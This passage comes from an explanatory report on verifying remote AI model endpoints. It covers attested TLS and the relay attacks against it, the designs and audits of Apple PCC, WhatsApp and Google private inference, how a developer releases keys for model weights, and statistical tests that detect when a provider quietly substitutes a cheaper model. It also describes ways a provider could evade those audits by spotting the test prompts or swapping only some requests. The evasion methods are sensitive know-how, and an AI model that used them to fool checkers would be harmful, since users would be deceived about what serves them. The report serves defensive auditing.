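A user who calls the model on the rented server sees only a web address. The user's program connects with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol secure websites use, and the endpoint presents a certificate for its domain name. Whoever obtained that certificate only had to show a certificate authority that they controlled the name, typically by putting a file or record where only the name's holder could. The authority didn't check the chip, program or model behind the name. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) note in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft for the IETF, that protocols like TLS establish trust in the other side's network identifiers but give no assurance about its hardware and software.

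The encrypted connection may also end before it reaches the model. Many services have a load balancer that decrypts incoming traffic and distributes it among servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the risk that such a load balancer could log thousands of requests in full while engineers troubleshoot a fault. The user would also see the same valid certificate if the endpoint ran a cheaper model or forwarded every prompt to another company.

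### Attested TLS

Attested TLS adds a signed report about the machine to the connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) was an early proposal, meant to spare programmers the details of attestation. In a simple version, the server and the client (the user's program) do the following:

1. Software inside the server's confidential virtual machine creates a key pair (*sk*, *pk*). The private key stays in protected memory.
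2. The software asks the processor for a report and puts H(*pk*) in REPORTDATA, the field whose contents the virtual machine chooses.
3. The server sends the client a certificate containing *pk* and the report.
4. The client verifies the report in the usual way.
5. The client hashes the *pk* in the certificate and compares the result with REPORTDATA.
6. The server signs the opening messages of the connection with *sk*, and the client checks that signature with *pk*.

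If the client skipped step 5, the operator could attach a genuine report to a certificate for its own key and read everything the client sent. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid certificate and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

The client should also check the domain name. Without that check, an attacker could redirect the connection to a different machine that runs the same approved software but belongs to someone else. Researchers call this a diversion attack, and it closely resembles the cuckoo attack on TPMs.

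### Before, during or after the handshake

A TLS connection opens with a handshake. The client sends a value computed from a secret number *x*, and the server sends one computed from a secret number *y*. Both can then calculate the same session secret, g^(xy), but an eavesdropper can't. The server also sends its certificate and a signature. The server can attest before, during or after the handshake.

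| Timing | How the report reaches the client | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | In a certificate that the server prepared earlier | TLS itself doesn't change | The report can't contain the client's nonce, so it may be old |
| During the handshake | In the handshake messages | The report can contain the client's nonce | Programmers have to modify TLS, and the designs that researchers analysed allow relay attacks |
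| After the handshake | Over the finished connection | The report can contain a value derived from the session secret | The client must hold back its data until the extra exchange succeeds |

*Insights from formal analysis* (Sardar, 2025) compares a design that attests before the handshake with one that attests during it. Both protected the report from alteration and kept the attestation key secret, but only the second ensured that the report was fresh. Neither tied the report to the session secret or properly authenticated the server.

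In a later conference talk, Sardar (2026) rated attestation during the TLS handshake as invasive because it changes the protocol, and attestation before the handshake as harder to deploy because it affects certificate authorities. Sardar found neither problem with attestation after the handshake.

### Relay attacks on attested TLS

In January 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM and Jean-Marie Jacquet of the University of Namur told an IETF working group that every current product using attestation during the handshake was open to relay attacks. They had used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. This account comes from *TLS and TEEs* by Cocos AI, one of the affected companies.

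The attacker sits between the client and a genuine server and opens a separate connection to each. Call the session secret with the client S₁ and the one with the server S₂. The client sends a nonce *N*, the attacker passes it to the server, and the server returns a truthful report. The attacker then gives that report to the client as its own. What the report contains determines whether the client notices:

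- REPORTDATA = H(*N*): the attack works. The nonce is correct, and nothing in the report concerns the connection.
- REPORTDATA = H(*N* ∥ *pk*): the attacker must present the server's public key to the client and sign with it, so the attack works only with a stolen copy of *sk*.
- REPORTDATA = H(*N* ∥ *e*), where *e* is a value derived from the session secret: the attack fails even if the attacker has *sk*. The server's report contains a value derived from S₂, and the client expects one derived from S₁. The attacker can't make the two secrets equal, because the client and the server each contribute a random number.

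(An attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge the report in all three cases.)

*Relay attacks in intra-handshake attestation* (Sardar, 2026) lists designs of the second kind as vulnerable, along with designs that add an "early exporter", a value that TLS derives before the two sides have agreed on their new secret. How much this vulnerability matters depends on how easily *sk* could leak. Sakurai argues that if the report includes the server's certificate, a relay attack requires a key from inside the protected environment, and under his assumptions only a physical attack could obtain that key. He would therefore rely on servers that attackers can't physically reach.

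That is reasonable for a server in a well-guarded building. But a software flaw could also expose *sk*, and anyone with a copy could use it until the server changed its key. The developer in the running example should prefer a design that includes the session secret, since the extra protection requires only one more exchange.

Vendors took the findings seriously. According to a timeline in an individual draft published by the IETF (2026), the researchers first told a vendor in October 2025 and the IETF in January 2026. Cocos AI issued an advisory in March, and the flaw was entered in the public vulnerability database with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In IETF records from July, the company Privasys acknowledges the same flaw in two of its software libraries. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable demonstration code on 22 July. The next day,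 the draft standard for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn by its authors.

A successor to that draft changes how the report refers to the connection and adds attestation after the handshake, so a server can attest again later. In the September version of their IETF draft, the critics maintain that the new method still allows relays because it includes no shared secret. Their draft represents their own views, not the IETF's. An IETF area director had asked the SEAT working group to exhaustively explore attestation during the handshake.

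Sardar and others propose attesting after the handshake instead, using RFC 9261, an existing standard that lets either side prove an additional identity over an open TLS connection. In a message to the working group signed Usama (2026), Sardar wrote that the formal analysis of this design was still in progress. Both approaches were drafts as of September 2026, so a developer buying an "attested TLS" product should ask what goes into the report.

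A service may be able to add such a check without rewriting its software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to one connection without changing the application, the TLS library or the certificate. Its developers tested it on a confidential virtual machine with a processor from the Chinese company Hygon.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

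Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in 2024, runs models that are too large for an iPhone or Mac. The user's device encrypts each request directly to keys that belong to particular servers, which Apple calls nodes. The load balancers in between don't have the keys to decrypt it, so PCC doesn't depend on TLS for its main protection.

Apple issues a certificate for a node's keys only after inspecting the node's hardware in two stages. During manufacturing, it inventories the components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the node and activates a tamper switch. When the node reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process.

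Those keys derive from a secret in the Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple's chips, and Apple says that nobody can copy or extract them. The node starts only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and it has no remote shell or debugging mode for administrators. The Secure Enclave discards the key to the user-data disk at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

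Apple also publishes the measurements of all PCC code in a transparency log, a public list to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove any without detection. Logs of this kind usually arrange the entries' hashes in a tree. With four software releases, the top of the tree is:

root = H( H(h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ H(h₃ ∥ h₄) )

The log's operator signs the root. To show that release 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ∥ h₂), and the client recomputes the root and checks the signature. The number of hashes grows logarithmically with the number of releases, so a log with 1,024 releases needs only ten. A similar calculation shows that the operator has only added entries since an older root, without changing past ones.

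When a node sends its attestation, the user's device checks the certificate and looks for the node's measurements in the log. If either check fails, the device doesn't encrypt the request for that node. Apple could still write software that stores prompts, but it would have to add that software to the public log before any iPhone would send data to a node running it.

The log doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the software before users send data to it. Apple promises to publish each release's image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or when related software updates become available, whichever is sooner. For up to three months, users could therefore send data to a release that outsiders can identify by its hash but haven't inspected.

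Intel and AMD exclude attackers who tamper with a running server from their threat models, but Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might get into a node and extract data. Apple therefore tries to stop the attacker from targeting a particular user. Requests travel through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and a single-use token shows that the user is entitled to the service without identifying them. The device then encrypts the request for only a small group of nodes. If there were 1,000 nodes and each request went to a random group of five, one compromised node could decrypt about 0.5 per cent of requests, and the attacker couldn't know in advance whose they would be.

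### What outsiders found in PCC

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools for running the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac, and source code for some components. Apple also offers rewards of up to $1 million, including $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined the software on users' devices. It confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the Private Cloud Compute (PCC) protocol, but found that Apple's servers didn't check tokens as Apple's documents and source code describe. The servers accepted tokens from another Mac, accepted "one-time" tokens two to five times, and skipped a signature check present in the published code. A value stored with each token could link a user's requests, though Apple gives the pieces needed to do this only to the node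 that handles the request.

None of these flaws let the researchers read someone else's prompts or get data sent to unlisted software. They matter here because the published code differed from the running service, and it took outsiders with specialised tools to notice. Dittmar and colleagues add that researchers can't rebuild PCC's programs from source code to check that they match what Apple ships. Inspectors therefore have to work from the compiled programs, which lack the labels that would make them easier to follow.

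### PCC on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud. This arrangement is much like the running example, with Apple as the developer and Google as the operator. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. According to Google Cloud, the GPUs are Blackwell GPUs, and Apple and Google wrote the open-source host software together.

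Apple counts the host's firmware and operating system, along with the confidential virtual machine, among the components it has to trust, and makes the host software follow its rules on transparency and administrator access. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet, so a key extracted from an unlisted server shouldn't be enough to join the fleet. For components that could leak user data, software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, because the program that reads users' requests is the one an attacker would most likely break into.

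Apple still controls which software its devices accept. It also said the service would reach its full set of protections gradually during the summer preview, so some of the protections it described were still planned.

### WhatsApp and Google

Meta built a similar service, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the phone opens an attested TLS session with a confidential virtual machine and checks that the machine's measurements appear in a ledger kept by a third party. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* identifies the third party as the network company Cloudflare. Using an outside party is an advantage over Apple's arrangement because Meta would need Cloudflare's help to hide or change an entry.

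| | PCC on Apple's chips | PCC on Google Cloud | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware checks | Apple photographs the parts, seals the server and checks it again on arrival | Apple keeps a ledger of every machine | Auditors found that reports didn't show whether a machine was Meta's |
| Key that protects requests | In the node's Secure Enclave, with a certificate from Apple | In a separate confidential virtual machine | A temporary key for the attested session |
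| Public record of software | Apple's own log | Apple promises to publish all programs | A log at Cloudflare |
| When the client refuses | The node's certificate is invalid or its software isn't in the log | Apple hasn't approved the software | The software isn't in the log |

The finding in the last column comes from *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. AMD makes the processors, and any genuine AMD server could produce an attestation report, so the report doesn't show that the server is Meta's. The auditors rated this problem as high-severity, along with several others. One would have let someone controlling the host change the virtual machine's behaviour by supplying settings or hardware descriptions at start-up. The auditors also noted that outsiders couldn't reproduce the virtual machine images.

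Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two high-severity findings about the attestation itself. First, reports originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, so an attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could have saved its report and TLS keys and used them indefinitely. Second, the phone did not verify the firmware version that the processor reported. Meta changed the phone's software to read the version from AMD's signed certificate instead, and to reject versions below a minimum.

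In March 2026 Sardar still listed Meta's system as open to relay attacks, and said that the auditors hadn't used formal methods. Meta may disagree with his assessment. A careful audit could plausibly miss such a flaw, because each message in a relay looks correct and an auditor would see the problem only by considering two connections together.

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs models on TPUs, its own accelerators. Google says that from the sixth generation of TPUs, only attested workloads run on the trusted nodes and administrators can't access those nodes. The nodes also attest to one another before they exchange user data. As with PCC, a relay run by another company hides the user's IP address. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the security company NCC Group found a timing weakness in the relay, which could sometimes reveal who a user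 was. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days auditing Google's system, but the audit left out the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps. The apps contain the code that decides whether to send data, so the audit can't show whether a phone would refuse to send data to an unapproved server.

### Approved software that misbehaves

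Even a perfect log and a genuine chip only identify the software, without showing whether it keeps users' data. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a small model of a PCC-like service. One server program converted photographs and kept nothing. A second returned the same photographs but also saved a gradient, a set of numbers that training uses to adjust a model. Both programs were in the test log, both passed attestation, and their outputs for 27 photographs were byte-for-byte identical. From each saved gradient of about 48 KB, the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the 64 × 64-pixel image used to compute it.

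The test used ordinary containers with a simulated root of trust. The researchers approved the bad program themselves, so the result is fairly unsurprising, and they don't claim that Apple does anything similar. But the result does show that correct answers and a logged measurement don't prove a service is harmless. Someone has to read the program and check in particular what it can store and where it can send data.

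### Releasing the key to the weights

The developer can use the same measurements to decide where its model may run. It encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the decryption key *w* in a key service on its own computers. Each time the rented server starts, its software sends the key service a fresh attestation that covers the processor, the GPUs and a new public key *K*. If every check passes, the service encrypts *w* with *K*, sends it, and records which server received it.

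If the weights use authenticated encryption, which detects changes to the ciphertext, the operator can't alter the stored file without causing decryption to fail.

If the developer uses the cloud provider's own key service for convenience, the provider might be able to release *w* without any attestation. Running the service elsewhere avoids this, but a server that restarts while the service is offline can't load the model. A developer with customers around the clock would probably want to run the service in at least two places.

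The list of approved measurements becomes as sensitive as the key. Every software update has a new measurement, so someone at the developer has to add it to the list before the update can run. An employee who could do this alone could approve a program that copies the weights to a disk. Requiring two people to approve each change would help. The developer could also refuse to release *w* to software that isn't in a public log, since a thief would then have to publish evidence of the malicious program.

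The key service's records also give the developer a rough way to detect suspicious key releases. If 50 servers each restart about once a month, the service should release the key *w* about 50 times a month. If it released the key 80 times, somebody should find out why, even if all 80 requests came with valid reports. But this check comes too late for weights that have already leaked, and changing the key protects only later versions of the model.

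### When the measurement identifies the model

Users of the endpoint may care more about which model answers them than about the server's software. That software is usually a general program that loads the weights from a separate file after it starts. If the measurement covers only the program, a user who checks it learns, for example, which version of an inference server the endpoint runs, but not which model it loaded. The model could be the promised one, a smaller one, or one that somebody retrained to give biased answers.

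There are several ways to extend the measurement to the weights, *W*:

- The developer can build the weights into the disk image, so that the image's measurement changes if the weights do. This is simple, but every change of model then requires a new image.
- The measured program can contain the expected value of H(*W*) and refuse any other file. The program's measurement then identifies the model indirectly, and anyone who can read the program can confirm it.
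- The program can hash whatever file it is given and add the result to a measurement register, R_new = H(R_old ∥ H(*W*)), before loading it. The client can then see which file the server loaded, and the program can serve different models without changing.

The key service offers a weaker version of the same assurance. If the measured program accepts only weights that decrypt correctly with *w*, and only the developer has ever had *w*, then the developer must have encrypted the model that is running. Users would still have to trust the developer about which model that was.

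Hashing a 1 TB model file at 2 GB per second would take more than eight minutes, which is tolerable at start-up but not for every request. A tree of hashes lets the server check each block as it reads it.

Apple protects PCC's model files with the same integrity scheme it uses for PCC's code and for the Signed System Volume. However, Apple promises to record measurements of code in the public log, and each request specifies which model to use. A node may therefore hold more than one model, so a log entry alone may not identify the model that replied.

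Some inputs outside the weights can also change the model's answers. A system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) may matter as much as the weights, and so may a small add-on file that adapts the model to a particular task. NCC Group's *WhatsApp Message Summarization* (2025) included transparency proofs for prompts as well as virtual machine images.

A model's file format can also undermine the measurement of the program. Trail of Bits noted that WhatsApp's servers stored models as "pickle" files, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. An attacker who replaced such a file could change what the server did without changing the program's measurement. The auditors listed this only as an informational finding, but a developer should use a format that holds only numbers.

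### What users still have to trust

All these checks run in the client software, which most users can't inspect. Apple writes the software on both the iPhone and the server, and Meta writes the WhatsApp app. A company that wanted to read prompts could release an app that skipped the check, perhaps to only a few people, and the server's log wouldn't show it. Web pages are worse because the site sends the checking code again at each visit and can change it at any time. A business that calls the endpoint from its own computers is better off because it can run a verifier it chose and reviewed.

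A log also needs monitoring. A dishonest log-keeper could show one user a version that includes a malicious release and show everyone else a version without it, and each version would pass its own checks. Clients or independent auditors can detect this only by comparing the signed roots they have received. Even an entry that everyone can see is of little use if nobody examines the software behind it.

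The client also depends on reference values, because a hash is only useful once somebody has matched it to a program they have examined. If outsiders can rebuild the program from source code and get the same hash, they don't have to take the publisher's word for which program the hash represents. Outsiders couldn't do this for PCC when Dittmar and colleagues studied it, or for WhatsApp's images when Trail of Bits studied them. The publisher must also remove old values promptly, or an operator could run a version with a known flaw and the client would still accept it.

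Finally, users depend on the hardware vendor's honesty and on its attestation keys staying secret. If two vendors' signatures are required, as Apple does for some components on Google Cloud, one stolen key shouldn't be enough to forge an attestation. The second signature helps less if the operator makes one of the chips. For example, if a Google server needed signatures from both Intel's hardware and Google's Titan chip, an outsider would have to defeat both, but Google would have to defeat only Intel's.

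## Checking an endpoint that offers no attestation

When an endpoint offers no attestation, the user has to judge the model by its answers. The provider could serve a smaller model, a compressed copy or another company's model under the advertised name. The user normally receives only text, but some providers also return token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) was.

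Such model substitution can be profitable. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $0.15 for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. A reseller that charged for GPT-6 Sol and served gpt-oss-120b would keep almost the whole price. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, saves less money but is harder to notice. A provider may also substitute a model without meaning to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a busy service might redirect requests to a less heavily used version of the model.

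### Identifying prompts

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several open models such questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family or developer, but they correctly gave their size or quantisation level less than 5 per cent of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to call itself Llama, which often worked in the tests.

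A tool called LLMmap sends prompts that different models tend to answer differently, then compares the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. The checker needs only the endpoint's text responses, but the match will be wrong if the real model isn't in the database.

Miao and colleagues use even simpler prompts, which ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models asked to choose "at random" pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The checker asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with those from the official endpoint. For the four models whose costs the researchers calculated, the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the test reached the right decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time, including when the substitute came from the same family.

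Quantised copies are harder to identify by style. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantised versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares many answers from the endpoint with many answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. For one prompt, their statistic is:

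D = A_RR + A_EE − 2A_RE

A_RR is the average number of matching positions between two reference answers, A_EE is the average between two endpoint answers, and A_RE is the average between a reference answer and an endpoint answer. If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero.

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long, and the averages are 12, 14 and 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To test whether 6 is unusually large, the checker repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates D. If 8 of 1,000 shuffles produce a D of 6 or more, the *p*-value is 0.008, and a checker using a limit of 0.01 would flag the endpoint.

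When given ten answers to each of 25 prompts, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as quantisation or a hidden watermark. But when Cai and colleagues used the same kind of test, it detected quantisation of a smaller model less than 20 per cent of the time.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use a different rule. They ask for obscure facts that the genuine model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. They then repeat the questions to the official endpoint to see how often it contradicts itself, and take a cautious upper bound on that rate, p₀. If the suspect endpoint gives *k* mismatches in *n* answers, they flag it when:

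Pr(X ≥ *k*) < 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(*n*, p₀)

With p₀ = 0.10 and *n* = 100, a genuine endpoint would produce 15 or more mismatches up to 7.3 per cent of the time and 16 or more up to 4.0 per cent of the time. An endpoint therefore fails if it produces at least 16 mismatches. When Fang and colleagues compared four models, each disagreed with another's stored answers on 21 to 56 per cent of such questions, so a complete substitution would usually fail.

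### Token probabilities

If the endpoint returns token probabilities, a checker with the model's weights can run the same text and compare the probabilities. This is more sensitive than comparing text, but many providers don't return them. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 for each token, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. Outsiders also can't use this method on proprietary models, because they don't have the weights.

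In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, so they don't need the model's weights. They repeatedly request a single output token and average the log probabilities. This detected one step of additional training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, the method would miss a model swap made before the first measurement.

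### Recomputation

A party that holds the weights can also repeat the computation. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates the text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the fingerprints. *TOPLOC* reports that the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.

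Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that TOPLOC's single threshold, meant to work for all models, failed to detect small changes such as quantisation. They also point out that a fingerprint proves only that the genuine model could have processed the text. A provider could generate the text some other way and then run it through the genuine model, though it would have to pay for running that model too.

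Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the provider chose each token. A model gives every possible token a score, ℓ. The software adds a random number *g*, multiplied by a setting called temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. When they don't, the checker calculates:

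δ = (ℓ[v] + *T*·*g*[v]) − (ℓ[c] + *T*·*g*[c])

Here v is the token the checker would have chosen and c is the one the provider returned. Suppose the totals are 4.3 for "large", 4.2 for "big" and 1.1 for "green", so the checker would choose "large". If the provider returned "big", δ is 0.1, which could easily be a rounding difference. If it returned "green", δ is 3.2, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold measured on honest machines.

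In tests on three open models, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It sometimes needed several thousand to detect smaller changes, because a slightly altered model still produces mostly the same tokens.

Recomputation is more useful to the developer in the running example than to its users. The developer has the weights and can specify the seed, so it can check whether the rented server is running a compressed copy. Users can do the same only if the weights are public. They then don't need the provider's help, because they can set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token instead of using random numbers.

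Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace recomputation, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

| Method | What the checker needs | What it detects best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying prompts | Text and a record of how known models answer | A completely different model | Weak against quantisation, and a provider may recognise the prompts |
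| Two-sample test | Text from the endpoint and from a trusted copy | A general shift in the answers | Harmless changes also shift the answers |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities, and either the weights or earlier readings | Small changes to the weights | Many providers don't return them |
| Recomputation | The weights, and usually a shared seed or fingerprints | Quantisation and sampling errors | Usually needs the provider's cooperation |

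### Audits of commercial endpoints

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024. The companies said each endpoint served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from the published Llama model as GPT-3.5 was. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that the company didn't see the results before publication.

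In 2025, Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and compared the answers with those from their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used a temperature of zero, so identical systems should have given identical answers, but no answer matched exactly. They took this as a reason not to rely on exact comparison, since ordinary differences in hardware and software could explain the mismatches.

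Unofficial resellers gave more cause for suspicion. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular services. LLMmap identified a model other than the one advertised at 11 of the 24 endpoints (46 per cent), and three more gave answers unusually far from the official ones. On endpoints where the researchers knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent and missed 5 per cent, and errors of that size can't explain most of the mismatches.

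Individual matches are less certain. At two services, LLMmap matched the model offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but its score on a mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues would expect a much larger drop from a model that size, so LLMmap may have picked the wrong substitute.

An endpoint can also pass the identity test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent at Google's official endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. A service's price had no clear relationship to how much accuracy it lost.

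Fang and colleagues (2026) audited 28 endpoints on six platforms and flagged 7, most of them advertised as serving expensive proprietary models. None of these audits sampled the market at random, so their failure rates can't be compared directly or applied to providers in general.

### How many checks are enough

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by swapping only some requests. Suppose it swaps a share *s* at random, and the checker recognises every swapped answer. The chance of catching at least one swap in *n* independent checks is:

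1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one swapped answer when *s* = 0.05, the checker needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 checks. If the checker recognises only half of the swapped answers, it needs about twice as many.

| Share of requests swapped | Checks needed if every swap is recognised | Checks needed if half are recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
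| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

Real tests need more requests, because a single answer rarely proves anything. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 59 checks of an honest provider would produce at least one false alarm about 45 per cent of the time. The checker therefore has to look for more alarms than chance would explain.

In the earlier binomial example, suppose the genuine model's answers fail to match the stored ones 5 per cent of the time, and the substitute's 40 per cent. If the provider sends 5 per cent of requests to the substitute, the expected mismatch rate is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 6.75 per cent, or about 7 in 100 answers. That is well below the 16 needed to flag the endpoint. Cai and colleagues found a similar problem with the two-sample test. When a provider swapped 20 per cent of its answers for those of a quantised copy, the test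 flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

Newer methods do better. A version of Fang and colleagues' test that sends each question twice detected substitution 95 per cent of the time in simulations with 15 per cent of requests swapped. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that uses the claimed model's weights to find answers that model would be unlikely to give. With 200 requests, it detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a way to estimate, before an audit begins, how many requests it will need, and treats complete and partial substitution separately.

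The calculation also assumes that swaps don't depend on when or how the checker sends its requests. If the provider swaps models only at busy times, 59 checks made at night could all miss the swaps. The checker should spread its checks over the same hours, accounts and kinds of request as normal use.

### When the provider recognises the test

A provider that recognises every check can send the checks to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The checker would get a perfect result however many requests it sent. Cai and colleagues note that a provider could do this with well-known benchmark questions by keeping a list of them. A provider could also spot fairly easily that someone was asking for a random colour 50 times.

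Fang and colleagues try to make their questions look ordinary and generate new ones for each model, but don't claim security against a provider that recognises every question. A user could make the checks harder, though not impossible, to recognise by hiding them among real requests and sending them from an ordinary account.

Recomputation has an advantage here because the checker can decide what to examine after the provider has answered. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model on computers it didn't control. Its validators could check a random sample of the results. The computers' owners didn't know which results would be checked, and they lost their reward if a check failed. If a provider saves one cent by swapping a request and the checker examines one request in 100, a penalty of more than $1 for each swap caught makes cheating unprofitable on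 average.

Providers can also withhold information that a test needs. Several removed a feature after researchers used it to reconstruct complete token probabilities. In April 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method was reliable against a determined provider. Later tests need fewer requests and tolerate more variation, but those that rely on special questions still fail if the provider recognises the questions.

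### Innocent explanations

A genuine model can give different answers on different machines because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. GPUs add numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers.

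Changed settings can have a larger effect. Miao and colleagues changed only the instructions or settings of four models. When they had DeepSeek Flash answer in JSON, a structured text format, their test rejected the genuine model in at least 99 of 100 audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable and passed at least 69 per cent of the time after minor changes. A provider that adds a short system prompt to every request could therefore fail the test without swapping the model.

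Faulty software can also look like fraud. Anthropic disclosed a bug that went undetected for weeks and sometimes kept its service from choosing the most likely token, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Similarly, when Moonshot AI compared companies serving its Kimi K2 model, the model's tool use at some of them was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference.

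Checkers can reduce false accusations by measuring how much honest services vary. *API-TAIL* sets its threshold using a range of legitimate settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest endpoints. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes looking at which tool a model chooses, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice. It detected all 630 substitutions in its own tests.

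A user whose endpoint fails a test should first ask the provider what settings it uses, then repeat the test on the official endpoint with the same settings. A close match to a particular cheaper model is stronger evidence of substitution than a general mismatch with the official model. The contract should cover quantisation, since some customers will accept it if the provider tells them.

### What the answers can't reveal

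A reseller that forwards every prompt to the genuine model will pass all of these tests, even if it keeps a copy of every prompt and answer. The tests compare outputs, which copying doesn't change. A user with confidential data therefore can't tell from a pass who can read that data.

The answers don't identify the machine either. Karvonen and colleagues could measure small differences between types of GPU, but their method deliberately tolerates these, and two servers with the same type of GPU would look alike. If the operator in the running example copied the developer's weights to another country and ran them there, the developer's recomputation would still match. A pass on any of these tests is equally consistent with the rented server and with a stolen copy, whereas an attested endpoint whose measurement covers the weights can at least prove which model a protected machine has loaded.

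## Using a chip's identity to check its location

A protected server can prove which model it has loaded, but its report doesn't show where the server is. Most proposals for locating it combine the chip's identity with a measurement of how quickly the chip responds. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a fresh challenge quickly must be near the computer that sent the challenge.

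*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, compared this method with other ways of locating chips under export controls. GPS, the obvious alternative, has signals that are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

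### Turning delay into distance

The check needs a landmark server, which is a computer at a known place that the verifier trusts.

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
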